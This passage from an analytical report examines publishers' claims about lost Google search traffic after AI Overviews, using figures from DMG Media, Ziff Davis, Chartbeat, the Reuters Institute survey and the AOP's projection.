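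Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. Over a year, people who find that the overview usually answers their question might stop looking at the links below it, or stop scrolling even on pages without an overview. Hiding overviews for two weeks would not undo that habit, so the experiment would miss the clicks already lost to it. The true effect on news sites could therefore be larger than the table suggests, but nobody seems to have measured it.

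## What publishers report from their own sites

Several publishers have released figures on how many readers Google sends them. The losses they report range from 1% to 89%, largely because they measured different things.

### DMG Media's 89%

DMG Media, publisher of the Daily Mail and Metro, reported the highest figure in its *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation*, which it sent to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in the summer of 2025. For British searches on a computer, the Mail's click-through rate was 25.23% when it ranked in the top ten and Google showed no AI Overview. The rate was 2.79%, or 89% lower, when there was an overview and a visible link to the Mail. The gap was 87% on British phones and about the same in the United States. Authoritas, a company that tracks search results, collected the data in June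 and July 2025.

The 89% is therefore not a fall over time, although *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes it as one. It also isn't a fall in the Mail's total search traffic, because most searches had no overview. Among 5,000 keywords from DMG Media's Search Console data, 7.5% showed overviews in Britain in April 2025 and nearly 14% did by July. If every keyword had brought the same number of clicks, losing 89% of clicks on 14% of keywords would have reduced the total by about 12%.

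Even for the affected searches, 89% is probably too high. A click-through rate of 25% is close to the filing's figure for a page ranked first (27.6%) and far above its figure for a page ranked tenth (2.4%). The searches without an overview probably included many where the Mail ranked first or where people specifically wanted the Mail. According to the filing, regular readers use Google as a shortcut, typing "Daily Mail" and a topic such as "Meghan Markle". *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that, in other research, Authoritas put the loss per search at almost 50%. That is much closer to the finding of the experiment that hid overviews, in which the first result lost 48% of its clicks.

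The filing also unfairly compares the 48% of Daily Mail searches that ended without a click in May 2024 with 68.8% a year later. The second figure covers only searches with an overview. Press Gazette's like-for-like figure for the second year was 54.9%.

In the same filing, DMG Media blamed Google's core update of June 30, 2025 as well as AI. It told the CMA that the update was having "a significant impact" on its traffic from Discover and from searches that didn't name its brands, and that the Mail seemed to be suffering more than other news publishers. It had lost around half its referral traffic to each of the core updates in 2018 and 2019. Authoritas was collecting its click-through data while the 2025 update was under way.

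Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said links inside AI Overviews get higher click-through rates than the same links would outside them. DMG Media disputes both this and Liz Reid's claim about better-quality clicks. It compared its top 100 articles with overviews and its top 100 without, and found that visitors to the first group spent less time on the site. But the two groups contained different articles, so the difference may arise because people spend less time on a short explainer than on a long celebrity story.

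### Ziff Davis and Condé Nast

Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, told investors on November 6, 2026 that the company's referrals from unpaid Google results had fallen about 37% in the third quarter compared with a year earlier (Torossian, 2026, *Ziff Davis Google Referrals*). Referrals to the company, which owns CNET, IGN and Everyday Health, had fallen about 23% the year before. Together, the two falls leave it with less than half the Google visits it had in the third quarter of 2024 (0.77 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49).

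The 37% fall covers the year after the one-third fall, though the two figures are similar. The 23% fall covers most of the period Chartbeat measured, so Ziff Davis was then losing search traffic more slowly than the average site in Chartbeat's data. Most Ziff Davis brands aren't news sites, and Shah said the technology and shopping brands had the steepest declines.

Revenue fell much less, by 5.6% in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025 Shah had estimated that 35% of revenue depended on traffic and that half of this came from search, which made about 17.5% of revenue vulnerable (Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*). By that estimate, losing 37% of search visits should reduce revenue by about 6.5%. The match may be partly luck, because technology and shopping revenue fell only 3.8% despite steeper search losses.

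Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, said search's share of the company's visits had fallen from a majority to 25%, PPC Land reported, while revenue rose in 2025. Assuming search began at 50%, search visits fell by two-thirds if the company's other visits stayed level, or by half if other visits grew enough to keep the total level. Lynch's statement is consistent with either, and without a starting date it's impossible to tell how fast the change happened.

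### The trade bodies' figures

Digital Content Next, an American trade association of online publishers, surveyed its members about search referrals in May and June 2025. Nineteen companies supplied data. The median fall from a year earlier was 10% overall, 7% for news publishers and 14% for the rest. Abu-Fadel reports that individual falls ranged from 1% to 25%. The association's chief executive, Jason Kint, emphasised the worst weeks, in which news brands lost 16% and the others 17%.

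These losses are smaller than those Chartbeat measured, but the survey ended just as the decline was steepening. A median also gives every company the same weight, while Chartbeat's pooled total depends mostly on the sites with the most search traffic.

Britain's Professional Publishers Association, which represents magazine and specialist publishers, gave the CMA examples from individual members. A lifestyle magazine still ranked on the first page for a search about getting rid of an insect, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. Traffic to a car publisher's first-ranked articles fell 25%, although the publisher's search visibility rose 7%.

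The car publisher's example is the most informative because it comes close to ruling out a change in ranking. The insect example is weaker because a page can fall from second place to ninth and still be on the first page. A trade body chose both examples to support its argument, so they show that such losses happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Other publishers told the Reuters Institute that little had changed for them. The 1% fall at one Digital Content Next member and a set of advertising figures make that believable. Index Exchange, a marketplace for online ads, found that ad requests from news sites fell 7% in a year, while those from health and careers sites fell 40% to 50%, according to PPC Land. Pages send these requests when they have ad space to fill, so the numbers roughly follow page views from all sources. The difference fits with Google's practice of mostly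 keeping overviews off hard news. Small sites also lost a larger share of their search traffic than large ones.

At the other extreme, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei wrote that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios (VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*), but he gave no figure for Axios. The Chartbeat figure quoted directly below is a 34% fall, so about two-thirds of the visits were still arriving.

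### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Publisher or group | Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMG Media | −89% | Click-through rate with an overview, compared with searches without one | June–July 2025 |
| Ziff Davis | −23% | Visits from unpaid Google results | Third quarter, 2024 to 2025 |
| Ziff Davis | −37% | Visits from unpaid Google results | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 |
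| Condé Nast | From a majority to 25% | Search's share of all visits | Starting date unknown |
| Digital Content Next | −10% | Search referrals at the median member | May–June, 2024 to 2025 |

Publishers can describe the same loss of traffic with very different figures. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits a month, 30,000 of them from search. Google then starts showing overviews on searches that used to bring 3,000 of those visits, and 89% of those 3,000 visits disappear. The site is left with 27,330 search visits, a fall of 9%. If its other visits don't change, search's share of the total falls from 30% to 28%. The publisher could truthfully report an 89% fall in click-through rate on those searches, a 9% fall in search traffic or a two-point fall in search's share.

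Converting DMG Media's 89% into lost visits requires knowing how many clicks the affected searches used to bring, which isn't in the filing. Doing the same for Condé Nast's share requires its total visits at both dates.

### What each side has at stake

DMG Media has a lot to gain from showing a large loss. In its 2025 filing, it asked the CMA to make Google pay for news used in AI answers, and in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, from early 2026, it asked for a payment rule immediately instead of after another 12 months. The company is also suing Google in the United States over its advertising technology, and it owns part of ProRata.ai, which is developing a rival answer engine. These interests may explain why the 2025 filing gives the 89% figure much more prominence than the effect on total traffic, though they don't make the click-through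 rates false.

Digital Content Next wants Google to sign licensing deals and wants regulators to treat AI Overviews as part of Google's search monopoly. Publishers have had little success in court so far. Abu-Fadel reports that the American judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims by Penske Media, a magazine publisher, and Chegg, an online study service, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

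Licensing could give publishers a reason to publicize a large loss, which helps them argue for a higher fee, but those Google already pays also have a reason to keep quiet. About 400 publishers take part in Google's News AI licensing pilot, including the Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times. Axios also takes part, but VandeHei evidently spoke publicly anyway.

Ziff Davis' figure seems the most reliable of the company accounts. It covers all unpaid Google referrals rather than selected searches, and executives don't usually want to exaggerate bad news to shareholders. But Google is a convenient explanation for a weak quarter, and Shah also told investors that the company was open to licensing deals.

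In August 2025, Reid replied for Google to such figures in general, complaining of flawed methods and isolated examples. That is a fair criticism of the 89% figure and the insect search. It applies less to Digital Content Next, which asked members for their overall search referrals and compared two periods that fell almost entirely after the American launch of overviews. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has since told the BBC that "the web is thriving". His statement, like Reid's that clicks were stable, includes no numbers that publishers can check.

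### What Search Console's AI report shows

In 2025 DMG Media asked the CMA to make Google report clicks from AI Overviews separately. The AI report that Google introduced in June 2026 showed only impressions, broken down by page, country, device and date. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains that two links to the same site in one AI answer count as a single impression in the site's total.

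Shah told investors that Google's AI features had shown links to Ziff Davis pages about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the company's clicks from Google Search. Those clicks came from every kind of search result, so the ratio doesn't show how often people followed the AI links.

Google added clicks and click-through rates to the Search Console report on December 1, 2026 (Southern, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, 2026). The CMA's rules would have required this for British users from December 3 anyway (Dobler, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*, 2026). The report still combines the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media had asked for separate figures, but the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says the regulator had not seen a convincing case for more detailed data.

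When Google announced the new figures, it claimed that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a group of sites and found that most did not, but warned that they weren't a fair sample of the web. AI impressions rose on every site between the two periods compared, but click-through rates fell on most.

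Even if Google's claim held for every site, it would be weak evidence about lost traffic. A site's overall click-through rate includes the times it appeared far down the results, where hardly anyone clicks, so a link near the top of the page can easily have a higher rate.

The AI report also can't measure lost clicks. If an overview links to a newspaper but halves the clicks on its ordinary link, the report would show how often the overview linked to the newspaper and how many people followed that link, but not how many clicks the ordinary link lost. If the overview cited only other sites, the newspaper would lose just as many clicks, but those searches would not appear in its AI report at all.

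### Whether opting out could serve as a test

Comparing a publisher's traffic before and after it removes its whole site from AI Overviews and AI Mode would be a poor test of their effect. A Google core update or a big news story in the same weeks could easily change traffic more than the opt-out did.

Page-level controls would allow a better test. The CMA requires Google to let publishers withhold single pages or directories from its AI search features, and forbids it to rank those pages lower in ordinary results. A newspaper could randomly choose half of its health articles, opt them out and compare the two halves over the same weeks. News events and ranking changes should affect both halves about equally. Articles on the same topic would have to be in the same half, because otherwise Google might replace an opted-out article on migraines with another from the same newspaper.

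Google told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible but would take nine months, or until about March 2027 if counted from the June 2026 decision. It had argued that the controls would force it to crawl pages constantly, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence of this. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer its opt-out controls worldwide, so publishers outside Britain may be able to run the same test.

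But even a well-run test would measure only what a publisher gains or loses by letting Google use its articles, because overviews based on other sites could still appear above the links to both halves. Measuring how much traffic news sites lose to overviews would require hiding the overviews from a random group of people, as Agarwal and Sen did. Google could do this for millions of users, including those on phones, and publish the number of extra clicks news sites received.

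## The 43% expectation and the traffic since

Newman invited the 280 executives who filled in the survey between November 18 and December 20, 2025. They were not a random sample, so the results don't support a margin of error for the whole industry.

### The question and the answers

Newman asked respondents to predict "how traffic from search engines might have changed in three years time". They answered on a slider from +100%, meaning search traffic would double, to −100%, meaning it would disappear. The average of the 268 answers was −43%.

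The survey question doesn't specify whose traffic it covers. Newman takes the answers to be about each respondent's own company, which is the natural reading, but some executives may have answered for the industry. The question also doesn't define "search engine". An executive whose site gets more readers from Discover than from Google's results pages could have included Discover or left it out. By late 2028, it may also be hard to decide whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

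The Reuters Institute reports that a few respondents expected to lose less than 20% of their search traffic over three years, while around a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. That fifth raised the 43% average considerably. If they expected losses of between 75% and 100%, the other respondents must have expected to lose only 29% to 35% on average.

The report's executive summary describes the expected decline as "not quite 'Google Zero'". Publishers use "Google Zero" to mean a future in which Google sends them no readers. Of the respondents, 53% were confident about their own business prospects, about the same as the year before, but only 38% were confident about journalism in general.

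That confidence is easier to understand because the average site gets little of its traffic from search. Google Search supplied 7.3% of page views in the Chartbeat data, so losing 43% of that traffic would directly remove about 3% of all page views.

Part of the expected loss may also come from the companies' own plans. The share of respondents who intended to put less effort into ordinary search optimisation was 25 percentage points higher than the share who intended to put in more. The gap was 42 points for service journalism (practical advice, such as how to renew a passport) and 32 points for "evergreen" articles, which stay useful for months or years. People find many such articles through search, so a publisher that stops writing them will lose search visits even if Google changes nothing.

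It isn't clear how far publishers carried out these plans. Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (October 2026) described some publishers experimenting with ways to appear in AI answers while still giving priority to ordinary search optimisation. Jessie Willms of the Guardian said the newer techniques weren't necessarily the top priority for anyone who hadn't "already done all the basics".

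### Why the average is not a forecast of total traffic

Newman's average gives every answer the same weight, whatever the size of the company. Suppose a national newspaper gets 9 million visits a month from search and expects to lose 20% of them, while a local site gets 1 million and expects to lose 80%. The average expectation is a 50% loss. But if both are right, their combined search traffic falls from 10 million visits to 7.4 million, a loss of 26%.

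An average of the falls at different companies can be nearly twice the fall in their total traffic. Chartbeat's figures show falls of 22% at large sites, 47% at medium sites and 60% at small sites. The simple average of these is 43%, which matches the executives' average by coincidence, but the combined fall was probably only 22% to 24%.

The survey's 43% average may differ from the expected fall in total traffic. The expected fall in the total would be smaller if the pessimistic answers came mostly from small publishers, and larger if executives at the largest publishers were the most worried.

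Visits can also move to companies outside the survey. An executive who expects to lose readers to a Substack newsletter will report a loss, but the newsletter's writer, who expects to gain them, probably wasn't invited to take part. Adding up established publishers' expectations would therefore miss some gains elsewhere, even if each publisher was right about its own traffic.

An average also doesn't show how sure people were. One executive might have set the slider at −45% after working through the company's figures. Another might have thought losses of 10% and 80% equally likely and chosen the middle. Both would have given the same answer to Newman's question, though the second executive was much less sure of it.

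In the Reuters Institute's survey the previous year, 74% of news leaders were worried about losing search traffic. Chartbeat had found no decline in that traffic at that point, and the steep fall came during the following year, so most news leaders anticipated the direction of the change. Their answers don't show how well they can predict the size of a fall. Nor can the 74% be compared with the 43% to conclude that publishers had become less worried, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is the size of a loss.

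### How the 43% relates to the 33%

Executives could not have arrived at 43% by extrapolating from the one-third fall, because Newman didn't publish the Chartbeat figure until January 12, 2026, more than three weeks after the survey closed. Chartbeat's comparison ends with November 2025, which wasn't over when the survey opened. Executives did know their own companies' traffic.

The expected 43% decline doesn't include the one-third fall, which had already happened by late 2025. Newman asked about traffic in three years' time, and in the report he describes the answer as a decline "over the next three years", so the starting point is late 2025.

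If Google Search traffic in November 2024 is set at 100, a fall of 33% leaves 67 in November 2025. A further fall of 43% from 67 would leave 38 in November 2028, which is 62% below the November 2024 level. The combined fall is smaller than 76%, the sum of the two percentages, because the second fall is measured from the lower 2025 level.

A loss of 43% over three years works out to about 17% a year, since 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 is about 0.57. If traffic kept falling by 33% a year, it would fall 70% over three years.

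| Google Search traffic, November | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If executives are right on average | 100 | 67 | 56 | 46 | 38 |
| If it falls 33% every year | 100 | 67 | 45 | 30 | 20 |

*The 2024 and 2025 values use Chartbeat's worldwide count. Later values assume an even rate of decline and, for the first row, that the executives' average applies to the same sites and to Google alone.*

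The executives expected search traffic to fall about half as fast each year as it had in Chartbeat's worldwide count. If traffic stood at 100 before the fall, news sites lost 33 points in one year, and the executives expected them to lose 29 more over the next three. Only those who predicted a loss of 70% or more thought traffic would keep falling as fast as it just had. They were the pessimistic fifth and anyone who chose a number between 70% and 75%.

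However, many respondents may not have experienced a 33% fall themselves. Search traffic to European sites fell 17% in the year to November 2025, the same yearly rate that the survey implied. A European executive whose site had followed that average and who answered −43% was predicting no slowdown. A typical member of Digital Content Next, whose search referrals had fallen 10%, would have been predicting a faster decline with the same answer. The expected slowdown comes from comparing two averages, and it doesn't show that most respondents thought the worst was over.

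PPC Land misread NewzDash's shares when it described the survey, and presented the expected 43% fall as coming on top of a loss of half of publishers' Google Search traffic in two years. A reader who combined those numbers would wrongly conclude that publishers expected to keep only about 28% of their 2023 search traffic.

### Search traffic by July 2026

Chartbeat's annual playbook for publishers, published in autumn 2026, offers an early test of the executives' expectation. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to an article that an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) gives the same figure.

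The 40% fall is measured from July 2025, four months before the survey opened, and search traffic was falling steeply in those months. The executives gave their 43% estimate after that part of the loss, so the two figures don't show that publishers have already lost almost all the search traffic they expected to lose by late 2028.

The playbook describes the decline as twice as steep as in the previous year, which implies that traffic fell by about 20% between July 2024 and July 2025. With July 2024 set at 100, traffic was at about 80 a year later and 48 the year after that, a fall of slightly more than half in two years.

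These numbers give a rough estimate of how much search traffic publishers lost after the survey. Chartbeat found no decline in search traffic during 2024, so the level in November 2024 was probably also about 100. The one-third fall then puts November 2025 at about 67. Traffic dropped to 48 by July 2026, a loss of about 28% in eight months.

At the pace the executives expected, search traffic would have fallen about 12% over those eight months. It seems to have fallen more than twice as fast. To reach the expected 43% decline by November 2028, it would now have to fall by only about another fifth, or about 10% a year.

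The 28% estimate could be wrong by several points. Chartbeat's count of "hundreds of publishers" may cover different sites from the 2,576 behind the one-third fall. The estimate also compares a November with a July, and if people search for less news in summer, some of the drop is seasonal. But the seasonal effect would have to account for more than half of the estimated loss to bring the decline down to the expected pace.

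The acceleration is harder to explain by the choice of months, because the 20% and 40% falls both compare one July with another. July 2024 was an exceptionally busy month for American political news, which probably made the 20% fall look larger than it would have after a normal July. If so, the decline sped up by more than the difference between the two figures. July 2026, the last month compared, was not obviously quiet, because the men's football World Cup ended then, and Chartbeat had expected it to be one of the events that brought publishers large audiences that year. Ziff Davis reported a similar acceleration in the decline of its own Google referrals, from a 23% fall to a 37% fall.

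Discover's decline also became steeper, according to Southern, while direct visits, clicks within sites and dark social grew. Chartbeat describes overall traffic in its network as steady in the second quarter of 2026. Overall traffic can hold steady while search traffic falls because Google Search supplies so few of the page views that modest growth elsewhere can replace the loss.

The steady total is an average for a worldwide network that includes non-news sites. Top American news sites did much worse. Their visits from all sources fell 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, according to Flynn and Fischer.

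### Search's share of page views by region

Chartbeat also publishes quarterly figures for search's share of page views in ten regions. Some cover only months after the survey, which avoids the problem with the July comparison. However, the figures are shares rather than traffic totals, and they combine Google Search with Discover and other search engines.

Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the second quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that search traffic fell in every region outside Africa and Central Asia. The declines were steepest in Southeast Asia, Southern Europe and Latin America, with page views from search "falling 5% in each region" since the first quarter. In Africa, search's share rose from 41% to 48%.

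The 5% could mean five percentage points or 5% of search's earlier share. If search supplied 25% of a region's page views, the first would reduce that to 20% and the second to just under 24%. PPC Land (2026) reads the figures as percentage points, which is probably correct, because Chartbeat gives the rise in Africa as a change in share and mixes the two expressions elsewhere. In Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the third quarter of 2025* (2025), the share of page views from loyal readers is "rising by 7%" in one region and falling by "9 percentage points" in another.

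Even a five-point fall in search's share of page views could partly reflect growth in other sources. In Southeast Asia, social media's share rose from 19% to 26% in the same quarter, which PPC Land took as a sign that readers there were moving from search to social media. But if search began at 25%, the growth in social media alone would have lowered search's share by about two points, even if search visits had held steady. The other three points would have to come from a fall in search visits or from growth in other sources.

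Central Asia's search traffic held up in the second quarter, but only after a steep drop in the first. Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the first quarter of 2026* (2026) names Central Asia and the Middle East as the two regions where search traffic "decreased sharply". PPC Land groups Central Asia with Africa as a region insulated from the decline, but it was less of an exception than the second-quarter figures suggest.

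Chartbeat gives no reason for Africa's large increase. Discover may be the cause, since Newman describes it as more important in countries where Android phones are common. African publishers get 82% of their page views on mobile devices, tied with Central Asia for the highest share of any region. If Discover began to send them more readers, Chartbeat's search category would grow even if visits from Google's results pages fell. Alternatively, Chartbeat may have few African clients, in which case a change at one or two large sites could move the region's figure. There is little evidence for either explanation.

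*Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that search's share of publishers' page views was lower in most regions in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In North America it fell from 21% to 12%, a drop of about two-fifths. The starting point was fairly high, because search traffic had risen in most regions in the third quarter of 2025.

The fourth quarter of 2025, when the survey took place, is a better starting point for testing the executives' expectation. Search supplied 16% of North American page views in that quarter and 12% nine months later, so its share fell by about a quarter. Rounding alone means the true decline could be anywhere from 19% to 30%.

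Southern warns that a lower share alone doesn't show that search sent fewer page views, but here it very probably did. Total page views would have had to grow by a third for page views from search to stay level while their share fell from 16% to 12%, and nothing suggests that North American publishers' traffic grew that much. If their total page views fell, as Similarweb's figures for American news sites suggest, page views from search fell by more than a quarter.

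The loss of about a quarter is close to the 28% estimated from Chartbeat's worldwide counts, although it covers only North America and includes Discover. Both figures suggest that traffic is falling much faster than the 17% a year that executives expected on average. But North America had already lost more search traffic than Europe by November 2025, so its figures may overstate the decline elsewhere.

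The same percentage loss would also affect regions very differently. If African publishers lost 43% of the search visits they had in the second quarter of 2026, they would lose about 21% of their page views. North American publishers, which got 12% of their page views from search, would lose about 5%. African publishers have so far not had the decline that Chartbeat found elsewhere.

### A projection for eight British publishers

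The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, has projected that Google will send leading UK publishers half as many readers by the third quarter of 2027. Reeves (2026) describes the method in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*. The AOP hired the consultancy DJB Strategies to analyse six months of traffic at eight large publishing groups, totalling 10.8 billion page views. Referrals from unpaid Google results fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025, and the AOP assumed that the decline would continue.

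The projected date comes from repeating that one fall every quarter. If traffic in the first quarter of 2025 was 100, it was 92.9 in the second. Another fall of 7.1% leaves 86.3 in the third. Traffic first drops below 50 with the tenth fall, in the third quarter of 2027.

A fall of 7.1% each quarter is about 26% a year. The projected decline is therefore steeper than the executives expected on average, but less steep than if the one-third fall continued.

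| Figure | Change | Yearly rate | Loss if it lasted three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' average expectation | −43% over three years | −17% | −43% |
| Chartbeat, July 2024 to July 2025 | about −20% | −20% | −49% |
| AOP, first to second quarter of 2025 | −7.1% | −26% | −59% |
| Chartbeat, November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | −33% | −70% |
| Chartbeat, July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | −40% | −78% |

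*The yearly rates and three-year losses are calculations, except for the executives' 43%. They show what each pace would lead to and are not forecasts.*

Six months of data contain only one change from quarter to quarter, so the whole projection depends on it. That change is also from winter to spring. If people normally search for slightly less news in the second quarter than in the first, part of the 7.1% fall would be seasonal and would reverse the following winter. With a normal seasonal dip of 3%, the underlying decline would be 4.2% a quarter, and traffic would not halve until early 2029. The AOP could have checked this by comparing the second quarter of 2025 with the same quarter a year earlier, as Chartbeat and Digital Content Next did.

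Other features of the study could make the projection too low. DJB Strategies removed "long-tail" pages, which each get few visits, leaving pages that made up about 80% of total traffic. Many long-tail pages are probably old reference articles that people find through search, and AI Overviews tend to appear on searches for such information. The data also end in June 2025, a year before the AOP published them, and Chartbeat's worldwide counts fell much faster after that June. Reeves adds that the projection doesn't allow for people returning to publishers' sites less often as they get used to AI tools.

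The headline's "set to halve" is stronger than the article, where Reeves projects this only if the trend continues. Reeves also writes that search traffic is declining because of growing AI use and that the study provides "concrete data to prove it". The traffic data don't prove that AI is the cause. AI Overviews spread during the second quarter of 2025, but the season, the news or Google's ranking changes could also have contributed to a fall between two quarters.

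The second part of the AOP's study, a consumer survey by the polling company Ipsos, gives some evidence on whether the decline is likely to slow. *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) reports that, for the kinds of search that matter most to British publishers, 41% of people said they would click on at least one news or media link in ordinary Google results with no AI summary. The figure was 37% for AI Mode and 26% for ChatGPT.

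Buttle, whose consultancy did the study, argues from this that publishers' losses depend on which kind of AI search people adopt. Google's AI products still send readers to publishers, though far fewer than before, while ChatGPT is designed to meet people's needs inside its own app. On the Ipsos figures, a complete move from ordinary Google results to AI Mode would cut the number of people clicking on news by about 10%, compared with 37% for a complete move to ChatGPT. Buttle therefore expects Google to remain an important source of traffic for years. That would fit the slower decline executives expected better than the 2026 counts do.

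The weakness of this argument is that Ipsos asked people what they would do, and earlier survey answers about clicking did not match Pew's browsing records well. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people using AI Mode made 44% fewer clicks to websites per search than people who saw Google without overviews. That result is exploratory and covers all websites, but it is based on what people did, and the gap is more than four times as large as the one in the Ipsos survey.
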